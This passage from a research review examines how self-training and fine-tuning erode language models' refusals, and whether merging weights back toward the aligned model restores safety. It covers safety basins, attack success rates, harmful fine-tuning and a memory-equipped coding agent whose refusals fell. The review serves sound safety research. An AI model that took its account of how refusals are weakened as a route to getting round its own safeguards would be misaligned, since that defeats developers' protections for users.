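A weak starting model also makes the drop harder to interpret. HarmBench probably counts a reply as safe if it is too muddled to be harmful, so part of the drop may reflect more coherent writing. This doesn't explain the RedCode-Gen results, where only a clear refusal counts as safe, and irrelevant or broken code does not. AgentGen and SEAgent avoid the problem of a weak starting model because both started from post-trained models.

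Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested a case closer to the one merging is meant for. They took three safety-trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) and trained each for 500 steps (weight updates) with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, which trains on mathematics problems that the model generates. The models refused 96–99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench before this training and about 70–75% after it, so a merge would have roughly 25 percentage points of refusal to restore. This loss is much bigger than most of those Shao and colleagues found, which makes sense if their Absolute Zero models refused fewer harmful requests to begin with.

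### Gradual decline

To see when safety is lost, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the 7B general and coding models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, with no sudden collapse. A jump of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because each score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points and the published curves are smoothed.

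The models in Liu and colleagues' runs lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off. The fourth-power theorem instead predicts a slow start, although it covers only very short training times.

Liu and colleagues' models had already suffered 60–80% of their eventual safety loss by step 200, which weakens the case for using an early checkpoint instead of a merge. An early checkpoint would be a good tradeoff only if the models gained skill even faster than they lost safety. That may happen, since *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a common pattern in which self-training improves performance in early rounds, then stops helping and finally makes it worse. Testing this would require plotting skill and safety from the same run.

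All these curves follow the path that training took, so none shows how safety changes with the mixing weight λ.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Shao and colleagues inspected the puzzles and solutions that the 7B coding model had generated for itself and found ordinary programming tasks with nothing harmful in them. The model therefore can't have become less safe by copying harmful examples.

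Harmless text that people wrote or collected can do the same damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models for only 25 updates on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. On HEx-PHI, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%. Even a Llama model given 10,000 extra safety examples beforehand rose from 0% to 59.6%.

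Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disconnects it from the decision to refuse. To test this, they read out the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last. They then computed a margin, the highest score among words that begin a refusal minus the highest score among words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the margin becomes positive near the output, so the model refuses. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rises through the layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and goes higher, so the margin never becomes positive.

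Copying the final layer's activity for the same request from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin. The layer-by-layer readings are better evidence that fine-tuning did not erase the refusal signal, because the final layer's activity determines the next word almost directly and carries the effects of every earlier layer.

If that account is right, it is encouraging for merging, because moving the weights back would only need to shift the balance toward safety. It also suggests that filtering the self-generated data would not be enough. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose updates conflicted least with safety. For one version of Llama, this reduced the ASR after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%, which is still very high. When they used a different ranking method, another version had a higher ASR than after training on random examples.

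These numbers probably overstate what self-training does, because the training was harsh enough to cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples. Training only LoRA's add-on matrices did far less harm at first. Llama's ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples, though it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues' results also bear on an objection that *SEABench* (2026) raises to the self-training studies. It criticises Shao and colleagues for reporting an overall decline without tracing particular failures to self-evolution. I think this objection is weaker when the weights change, because the models before and after differ only in training. But comparing them can't show that *self-generated* data caused the decline, and harmless data from elsewhere evidently does similar damage. Merging experiments on ordinary fine-tuned models are therefore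 more relevant to self-training than they might otherwise be.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Self-training can use reinforcement learning, as Absolute Zero does, or supervised fine-tuning on answers that pass a filter. Shao and colleagues compared the two on the 7B coding model, which began with a safe rate of 70.5%. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate by 7 points, to 63.5%. Fine-tuning the original model on all the correct solutions from the self-play run lowered it by 18.25 points, to 52.25%.

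One possible reason is that reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written, to which it already assigns high probability. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that on-policy methods reach the same accuracy on a new task as supervised fine-tuning while changing the model's outputs less, as measured by KL divergence from the starting model. A smaller divergence on the new task predicted less forgetting of other abilities. One of the on-policy methods samples answers and trains on the correct ones, much like Yuan and colleagues' filtering loop, so a supervised loop may share the advantage if it trains on answers the current model has just written. Shao and colleagues' comparison did not meet this condition, because the original model trained on many solutions written by later versions of the model.

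*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and with supervised training that uses on-policy answers. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee little forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that when models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, their safety scores fell as divergence grew, though larger models were less affected.

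The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may affect forgetting more than the source of the training answers does. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the two separately while training weaker models to imitate stronger ones, and found that the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. Shao and colleagues do not report matching learning rates in their comparison, so differences in learning rate may have contributed to their result.

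Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, go further and report that reinforcement learning with checkable answers maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose that a model can take various lines of reasoning on a prompt, and that each has a fixed chance g of earning the reward and a fixed chance s of being safe. Training with a penalty of strength β on divergence from the starting model multiplies the probability of each line by a factor proportional to w = exp(g/β). The resulting change in safety is

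change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average E are over the starting model's lines of reasoning. Take two equally likely lines, one always safe and the other never. If both earn the reward equally often, safety stays at 50%. If only the unsafe one earns it and β = 1, safety falls to 27%.

The formula treats each prompt separately, which leaves out much of the problem. No reply to a harmful request earns a mathematics reward, so w is the same for every line of reasoning and the predicted change is zero. In a real network, the same weights produce all the answers, so an update that improves mathematics can also change the reply to a harmful request.

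The results from Cho and colleagues still conflict with the 25-point loss that Liu and colleagues found, although both groups used reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues penalised divergence from the starting model and stopped training early, while the training objectives that Liu and colleagues give for their two loops include no such penalty. Cho and colleagues also trained on existing mathematics questions instead of self-generated ones. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning probably leaves less damage for a merge to repair, but it may still leave some.

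### Repairing the loss or preventing it

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the 7B general model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, using 1,000 pairs from a public safety dataset. The HarmBench safe rate had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% after self-training, and DPO raised it to 62.75%. They describe the recovery as partial, but the model regained 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost, leaving a gap of only five out of 400 requests. They did not test merging, but their deployment checklist recommends being able to return to an earlier safe version, which amounts to a merge at λ = 0 and gives up all the new skill.

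Guo and colleagues had more success with less data. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one Llama model's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. The DPO result may differ because Guo and colleagues' models had learned to refuse before fine-tuning began, whereas the Absolute Zero model had little such training to recover. If ten examples can repair an aligned model, needing no safety data is a smaller advantage for merging than it first appears, and researchers should compare the two methods directly.

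Another option is to protect safety during training. Liu and colleagues identify a set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contribute to refusals, then penalise changes in their activity. They report that this preserves safety better than adding a safety reward.

A safety reward can still work well. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a method called Self-Improving Pretraining. A 1.4-billion-weight Llama 2 model reads part of a document and writes 16 versions of the next 128 tokens. A stronger model judges these and the original text for safety and quality, and training favours the best over the worst. The average score on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it slightly, to 75.5. General ability also improved a little. A model trained from scratch with the method scored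 97.5 for safety, against 85.2 with ordinary pretraining.

This result shows that self-improvement need not erode safety, but the safety came from outside the model being trained. The judge was a separate 8-billion-weight model that had already been post-trained, and Tan and colleagues had also trained it to recognise unsafe text. In the from-scratch experiment, ordinary training on text that a stronger model had rewritten scored 96.7, so most of the gain did not depend on the model learning from its own output. The tests also used the same safety question that the judge answered during training, which favours the method.

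Without a judge, a model that trained on its own single continuation of each passage ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which Tan and colleagues note were safe.

### Drift without any change to the weights

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B store strategies from its past work, then put them in its prompt. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Adding a note to treat its memories as references raised the rate to 66.9%. Merging cannot help here, because averaging two identical sets of weights changes nothing.

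Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, also study self-improvement of this kind, although their notation suggests a new model in every cycle. Qwen3-8B answers a question, the system evaluates the answer, and the evaluation goes into a prompt asking for a better one. They describe no update to the weights. Across 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, they track changes with a Goal Drift Index:

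GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

The semantic term compares the meaning of the new answer with that of the first, using numerical representations of the text. The lexical term compares word frequencies, and the structural term compares features such as length and the presence of code blocks. The distributional term measures how far recent answers, as a group, have moved from the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the four coefficients to human labels of drift, and the process stops if the index exceeds about 0.44. The index averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness.

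The index measures how far an answer differs from the first one, not whether the model has become less safe. A change of format can add up to 0.21, nearly half the threshold, even if it makes the answer clearer. A model that started unsafe and stayed that way would score zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on a reasonably aligned starting point. They also ran no comparison without monitoring, so the low averages don't establish that their safeguards prevented drift. Someone could apply the index to successive checkpoints in a self-training loop to detect changes in behaviour with little computation, but they would still need to test the model with harmful requests to learn whether a change was dangerous.

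## Measurements of safety between and around checkpoints

When researchers move an aligned model's weights in small steps and test the model at each step, its safety usually holds steady for some distance and then drops sharply. This is weaker evidence about merging than it seems, because many of the experiments moved the weights in random directions or back towards a pretrained base, rather than towards a self-trained checkpoint. The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden.

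### How a sweep works

To make a one-dimensional sweep, a researcher starts from some weights θ, chooses a direction d, moves along it in equal steps and runs the same test at every stop. If S is the test score, the result is the curve

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where α sets how far the weights have moved. If θ is the aligned start and d is the task vector, then α is the mixing weight λ and every stop is a merged model.

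In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured safety along lines of this kind and along random directions, which need only one model. To make a random direction, they drew a random number for every weight, then rescaled the numbers so that the change to each layer was as large as the layer itself. A step of α = 0.1 therefore changes each layer by a tenth of its size.

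The typical cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is √(2/(πn)) for a model with n weights, or about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion. Suppose a model becomes unsafe once its weights move one unit in some critical direction. Moving the weights along a task vector that points that way makes the model unsafe after one unit, but moving them in a random direction takes about 100,000 units. Peng and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to plot a training run. Random directions would have shown almost none of the change in the weights, so they used the line between the run's first and last checkpoints.

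### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues shifted the weights of four aligned models in random directions: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They took 20 steps on each axis. At each point they gave the model the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench and searched its replies for keywords that signal a refusal. For all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed unchanged near the original weights and then rose abruptly. They named the flat region a *safety basin*. Its width and depth varied between models, and it was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 than for the 7-billion one.

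By contrast, Llama-2's capability, measured on three MMLU subjects, changed gradually along a random direction, and the original weights weren't always the best. For example, the model did slightly better on US foreign policy at α = 0.15.

A model could become unsafe and still be capable. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 solved a short arithmetic problem correctly and also began writing fluent instructions for spreading a computer virus. At α = 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but claimed that the arithmetic problem lacked information. At ±0.5 it wrote nonsense, which a keyword search counts as a successful attack, so the outermost part of the "unsafe" region is partly an artefact. Most of the region is not an artefact, because the model stayed fluent until α was about 0.4. Measurements with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, also showed a basin, as did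 measurements with a second set of harmful prompts.

It is unclear how steep the step is, because neighbouring stops in the random sweep were about 5% of the weights' size apart, and any fall between two stops looks vertical. The weights that Wang compared in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 before and after post-training, so they had moved by at most about 3% of their size. The whole line between two such checkpoints would fit between two stops of the sweep.

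The shape also depends on the prompts. Without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Vicuna was at a local peak of attack success rate, so small random changes to its weights made it safer. The parabola that favours merging assumes instead that the aligned starting model is at a minimum of safety loss. Similarly, four of six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on the original Llama-2, but small random changes to its weights made them less effective. A merged model could therefore resist old jailbreaks merely because its weights have changed, without having recovered any safety training.

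### VISAGE and harmful fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in one number, VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)], subject to S(α) < S_max

Here S is the ASR in percent, S_max is 100, and α is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The score is averaged over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. If the ASR at five points is 0, 20, 60 and 100, with 0 occurring twice, the first four margins are 100, 100, 80 and 40. The condition seems to exclude the fifth point, so VISAGE is the mean of these four margins, which is 80.

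On that reading, the score depends little on width. A model with an ASR of 0 over a tenth of the range and 100 everywhere else would score 100, the same as a model with an ASR of 0 throughout. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, although Vicuna's score is 77.4 in a second table, with its default system prompt. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on harmful examples and tested them on all 520 AdvBench requests to see whether the score predicts vulnerability.

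| Harmful training examples | Llama-2-7B-chat, ASR % | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, ASR % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher VISAGE stayed slightly safer, as predicted. But with only two models to rank, the prediction had an even chance of being right by luck, and training on ten examples removed most of the safety of both. With 100 safe examples added to the 100 harmful ones, the ASR stayed close to zero.

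Peng and colleagues also mapped the ASR on a plane through the aligned Llama-2 and two fine-tuned versions of it. That plane contains the straight line from the aligned model to the harmfully trained one, so this is the part of their work closest to a merging experiment. Each epoch of harmful training took the model further from the aligned weights, and it ended outside the safe region. They say that this explains how fine-tuning compromises safety. It seems more like a description than an explanation, since the safe region is just the area where ASR is low. Training on harmful answers also teaches compliance directly, so safety could decline much more gradually along a self-training line.

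### The narrow basin in AsFT

Safety basins are much narrower in some directions than in others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's weights could move in each of two directions before safety crossed a threshold. The *alignment direction* is the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base, and the *harmful direction* comes from fine-tuning on harmful data.

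| Model | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

These figures are good evidence that a model's tolerance depends on the direction of the weight change, but they don't cover harmless training, which is the case that matters for self-training.

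Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is what endangers safety, because harmful updates have a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with that direction. But nearly every direction is at right angles to it, including the random ones in which Peng and colleagues found wide basins. Yang and colleagues report a higher similarity for random directions, 0.0085, and conclude that harmful updates are special. In a 7-billion-weight model, the similarity for independent random directions should be about 0.00001, so they probably drew or averaged theirs in an unusual way.

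Their training method, also called AsFT, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = task loss + c × ‖part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction‖²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. (They write λ for c, but it isn't a mixing weight.) The method works well. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to classify news articles on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Ordinary training led to harmful replies to 17.6% of malicious requests, and AsFT cut this to 4.0% with the same accuracy of 84.3%. Over four tasks the average fell from 35.5% to 6.9%, while accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. With no harmful examples in the news data, ordinary training produced only 2.4% harmful replies, so there was little to repair.

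AsFT may work in a similar way to merging. If the alignment direction is a single vector, a cosine similarity of 0.0006 means that more than 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared length is at right angles to it. The penalty is then almost the same as a penalty on distance from the aligned starting weights, which merging also reduces. This would explain why penalising movement *along* the alignment direction did nothing for safety. However, Yang and colleagues apply the formula to matrices, where the projection can cover many directions at once. Also, Lisa, a rival method that limits how far the weights drift, left 16.8% of replies harmful on the news task. A plain distance penalty of the same strength as AsFT's would be a better comparison than Lisa.

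### Distance is a poor guide to safety

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with several others around the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. For the worst case, they searched for the direction that damaged the model fastest, and every ability they tested had collapsed by the first stop. They also followed three fine-tuning directions:

- Towards Qwen's own long-context version of the model, safety behaved much as it did in random directions.
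- Towards a version trained on Alpaca, the basin was narrower and its edges steeper.
- Towards a version trained for ten steps on AdvBench's harmful content, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

They found a similar contrast between training on code with hidden security flaws and training on code without them. General knowledge was equally robust in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code. This could matter for a self-training loop that rewards programs only for producing the right output, because insecure code can pass that check.

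Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen's random-direction basin at about 251, measured as straight-line distance in weight space. Training on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.1 at one learning rate and 0.25 at a lower one. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin and so preserves earlier abilities. But a checkpoint can be well inside the radius and still be unsafe. Training on AdvBench moved the weights by only 0.07 in the run they measured, and their sweep shows that this kind of training destroys safety. Qwen's pretrained base, which lacks the instruction-tuned model's safety training, is only 26 away from that model, about a tenth of the radius.

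The same distances explain why these sweeps can't show how safety changes during a merge. Chen and colleagues scaled each fine-tuning direction to the same length as the random ones, which they tested at intervals of about 42. If they kept that spacing, the first test point in the Alpaca direction was at λ ≈ 13, far beyond the trained checkpoint at λ = 1. Only the long-context model, at a distance of 152, is far enough away for a few test points to fall between it and the original model.

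### Between a pretrained base and its aligned version

Other sweeps cover the whole line between a pretrained base (λ = 0) and an aligned model (λ = 1), including one by Peng and colleagues for Llama-2. With the chat model's usual prompt format, the attack success rate stayed level near λ = 1, which surprised them because fine-tuning breaks safety so easily. The results near λ = 0 are less reliable because the pretrained model often repeated the system prompt, and the keyword search wrongly counted the prompt's cautious wording as a refusal.

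Hu and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues' earlier interpolation study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the damage from alignment only by text prediction and task accuracy. Hu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

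The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma-3-12B and safety scores for Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU-Pro is a hard general-knowledge test, and IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions. Lower scores are safer on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, but higher scores are safer on ToxiGen.

| λ | Gemma MMLU-Pro, % | Gemma calibration error | Gemma IFEval, % | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
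|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked at 44.3% at λ = 0.4, where its calibration error was less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues found that the best λ for large models was around 0.4 to 0.5. In that range, however, Gemma's ToxiGen score was no better than the pretrained model's, so a developer who chose λ by accuracy and calibration would have lost all of the improvement that post-training had made on that toxicity test.

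ToxiGen drops sharply between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, but several measures unrelated to safety also change sharply there. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2% over that interval and by only 6.7 points between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, its calibration error on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 0.320 to 0.080, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.0% to 35.8%.

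The sharp change over the last tenth of the interpolation may be real, but a difference in how the researchers built or tested the merged models, such as a changed prompt format, could produce the same pattern. One comparison suggests a problem of this kind. At λ = 0.8, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0% on IFEval after SLERP but 36.4% after plain averaging. The two methods give practically identical weights for models this close, so the 22-point gap is hard to explain by the merge itself. Repeating the test at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 with one fixed prompt format would help show whether the sharp change is real.

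It is also somewhat unclear what the ToxiGen scores measure. Hu and colleagues describe them as a measure of toxic writing, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, whose standard version of ToxiGen asks the model whether a statement is hateful. Gemma scored 43.2 at every λ from 0 to 0.3, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to every question. If they used the standard version, the jump reflects an ability to recognise hateful statements and is weak evidence about refusals.

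### Is the pretrained base a safety floor?

Every merge that Hu and colleagues tested for safety scored worse than its pretrained base on one of the two tests. The Qwen merges all scored slightly below their base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored worse than theirs on WMDP, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These results are exceptions to their claim that no merge is less safe than the base. They rely on that claim, and on the base already being public, to conclude that merging adds no new risk.

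The gaps are small and have no error bars. The nine merges in each family also share most of their weights, so their results aren't independent. Gemma's higher WMDP scores may reflect better performance on multiple-choice questions in general, since most of the merges also beat the base on MMLU-Pro. But WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause harm, so the higher scores count against the claim even if they come from a general improvement.

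No mathematical result guarantees that an interpolated model will be at least as safe as the less safe endpoint, either. In the toy network with two weights, the halfway model's output was larger than that of either endpoint, and harmfulness could also be higher at the halfway point.

The base model is also a poor standard because it is bad at following instructions. At λ = 0.5, Gemma followed 47.5% of IFEval's instructions, compared with 19.4% for the base, while their ToxiGen scores were essentially the same. Someone who wanted harmful help would probably find the merged model more useful. A better argument for Hu and colleagues' conclusion is that anyone can already make the merge, since both original models are public, but this argument isn't relevant to whether a developer should deploy the merged model.

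### Beyond the trained checkpoint

A sweep can continue past λ = 1, which exaggerates whatever training changed. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) applies this to safety training alone, with λ = 0 as the instruction-tuned model before safety training and λ = 1 as the model after it. The experiments mainly used small models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, in which "refusing" meant producing a special null symbol. Related tests used Llama models.

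One study measured whether the model's internal activity for each input was closer to its average for safe inputs or its average for unsafe ones. The two groups moved further apart as λ rose from 0 to 1, and further still beyond 1. Behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. Going past λ = 1 made the model substantially more resistant to jailbreaks when it had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, the least effective training method tested.

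Hu and colleagues got the opposite result when they scaled up the weight change from all of Gemma-3-12B's post-training. Its IFEval score fell from 77.1% at λ = 1 to 64.5% at λ = 1.4 and 10.4% at λ = 2, and its score on hard mathematics fell from 55.8% to 0.6%. The results most likely differ because the two groups scaled different weight changes. Jain and colleagues found that the change from safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs, so scaling it has little effect on other behaviour, whereas full post-training changes almost everything the model does.

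A self-training task vector is more like full post-training, because it combines new skill with any damage to refusals. Going past λ = 1 would amplify both. Jain and colleagues' result is more encouraging for the ordinary range below 1. If self-training weakens refusals by partly reversing the change that safety training made, moving back towards the aligned starting model should gradually restore them.

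### Smooth curves, steps and the choice of test

The abrupt changes come mostly from tests that give each answer a pass or a fail, while finer measures tend to give smoother curves.

| Sweep | What the test measures | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, four chat models (Peng and colleagues) | Refusal or compliance | Flat, then a step |
| Random direction, Llama-2 (Peng and colleagues) | Scores in three MMLU subjects | Gradual |
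| Random direction, Qwen2.5-7B (Chen and colleagues) | Generated answers, pass or fail | Flat, then a steep fall |
| Qwen2.5-7B again (Chen and colleagues) | Likelihood of answers | Smooth |
| Pretrained to instruction-tuned, Gemma-3-12B (Hu and colleagues) | ToxiGen | Flat, a rise after λ = 0.5, then a jump at the end |
| Pretrained to instruction-tuned, Gemma-3-12B (Hu and colleagues) | Calibration error | Fairly steady, with a larger last step |
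| Before to after safety training (Jain and colleagues) | Separation of internal activity | Grows with λ |

Chen and colleagues' two results for Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative because they score the same model in different ways. The results match the sigmoid example, in which a steadily shrinking margin produces a sudden loss of refusals. Chen and colleagues also use them to argue that Peng and colleagues saw capability decline gradually because that earlier work relied on likelihoods. That may be only part of the reason, since an MMLU score normally counts right and wrong answers too.

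Even pass-or-fail scores can slope before they collapse. In Chen and colleagues' random sweep, Qwen's coding score was 0.88 at the original weights, 0.80 at α = 0.003, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. (Their α is the typical change to a single weight, so it isn't comparable with Peng and colleagues'.)

Pass-or-fail scoring can explain at most part of the step. In Chen and colleagues' sweeps of Qwen models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, showed no clear basin, the 7-billion-weight model showed one, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide. Larger models may start with bigger margins in favour of the right answer, so their weights can move further before any answer changes. The step would then depend on both the scoring and the model.

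A step matters to users whatever its cause, because they receive the model's replies, not its margins. It also makes relying on a single test of a merged model risky. A merge at λ = 0.5 that refuses nearly everything might be far from the edge of the basin, or just inside it, where another round of training could push it out. Testing several nearby values of λ would help a developer tell which.

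## Experiments that merge the whole model once

Farn and colleagues tested the proposal almost as stated, except that their models learned from existing datasets. They fine-tuned aligned models from three families on four tasks, using three random seeds, and merged each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. Merging reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning and kept the improvements on the tasks.

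### Merging with the aligned start

Farn and colleagues trained with LoRA, which makes the merge especially simple. The add-on that it trains is the product of two small matrices, B and A. The merged model is therefore

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λ(θ₀ + BA) = θ₀ + λBA

so merging at λ = 0.5 means halving the add-on.

Across values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, tested in steps of 0.1, the trade-off between task performance and attack success rate (ASR) changed smoothly. This is better evidence about merging than the sweeps that found steep-sided safety basins, because it follows the line along which a merge moves the weights. There could still be a sharp fall in safety between two neighbouring values. Merging also recovered some of the ability to follow instructions that the model had lost in fine-tuning. That would make sense if fine-tuning damages several abilities at once, because moving the weights back towards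 their starting values shrinks every change, whichever ability it affected.

Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance and do not report the values they chose. This method prevents anyone from picking the λ that happened to look best on the safety tests, but it doesn't protect safety. If the task score keeps rising up to λ = 1, the rule picks 0.9, which undoes only a tenth of the training. Without the chosen values, it is hard to know how far back a model had to move to become safer.

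The study also compared merging with two standard ways to restrain training, dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each step, while weight decay steadily shrinks the weights being trained. Weight decay is more similar to merging because, in LoRA training, it shrinks A and B, which pulls the model towards the aligned start while it is still learning. However, a developer can try nine values of λ on one finished model, whereas each strength of weight decay requires its own training run.

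Farn and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not test very large ones. They also tested the models on harmful requests without adversarial prompts, so their ASR is weak evidence of how well the models resist jailbreaks.

### How much skill and safety one merge keeps

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuning four aligned models with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They then compared Farn and colleagues' merge with their own method, which merges only selected layers. Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier, classified the models' replies to harmful requests from DirectHarm and HEx-PHI.

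Two fractions summarise a merge:

share of task gain kept = (merged − aligned) / (fine-tuned − aligned)

share of added harm removed = (fine-tuned − merged) / (fine-tuned − aligned)

Two percentages describe the effect of a merge. The first is the share of fine-tuning's gain in task accuracy that the merged model keeps, and the second is the share of fine-tuning's increase in harmful replies that merging removes. For example, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 73.80% to 78.24%, and the merged model scored 77.10%, which kept 74% of the gain (3.30 of 4.44 points). Fine-tuning also raised the percentage of harmful requests in DirectHarm that got a harmful reply from 11.3% to 28.3%. Merging lowered it to 13.5%, which removed 87% of the increase (14.8 of 17.0 points).

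The same calculation gives the following results for all eight cases. Each sequence lists the aligned model first, then the fine-tuned model, then the merged one.

| Model and task | Task accuracy, % | Harmful replies on DirectHarm, % | Gain kept | Added harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7 → 27.4 → 25.9 | 5.0 → 27.8 → 9.5 | 69% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2 → 72.6 → 64.5 | 5.0 → 12.5 → 8.1 | 53% | 59% |
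| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8 → 78.2 → 77.1 | 11.3 → 28.3 → 13.5 | 74% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4 → 78.8 → 77.4 | 11.3 → 23.5 → 14.2 | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4 → 70.1 → 69.3 | 18.2 → 25.3 → 17.4 | 93% | 111% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.6 → 79.6 → 78.5 | 18.2 → 26.0 → 17.6 | 82% | 108% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6 → 77.0 → 65.7 | 14.2 → 22.1 → 17.7 | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.2 → 78.8 → 77.6 | 14.2 → 20.2 → 14.9 | 79% | 88% |

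A figure above 100% means that the merged model gave fewer harmful replies than the aligned model. Over the eight cases combined, merging kept 65% of the points gained and removed 82% of the harm added on DirectHarm and 60% on HEx-PHI. These results are roughly in line with the favourable case with two parabolas, which predicts 75% for both fractions at λ = 0.5, though merging kept a bit less of the skill gained.

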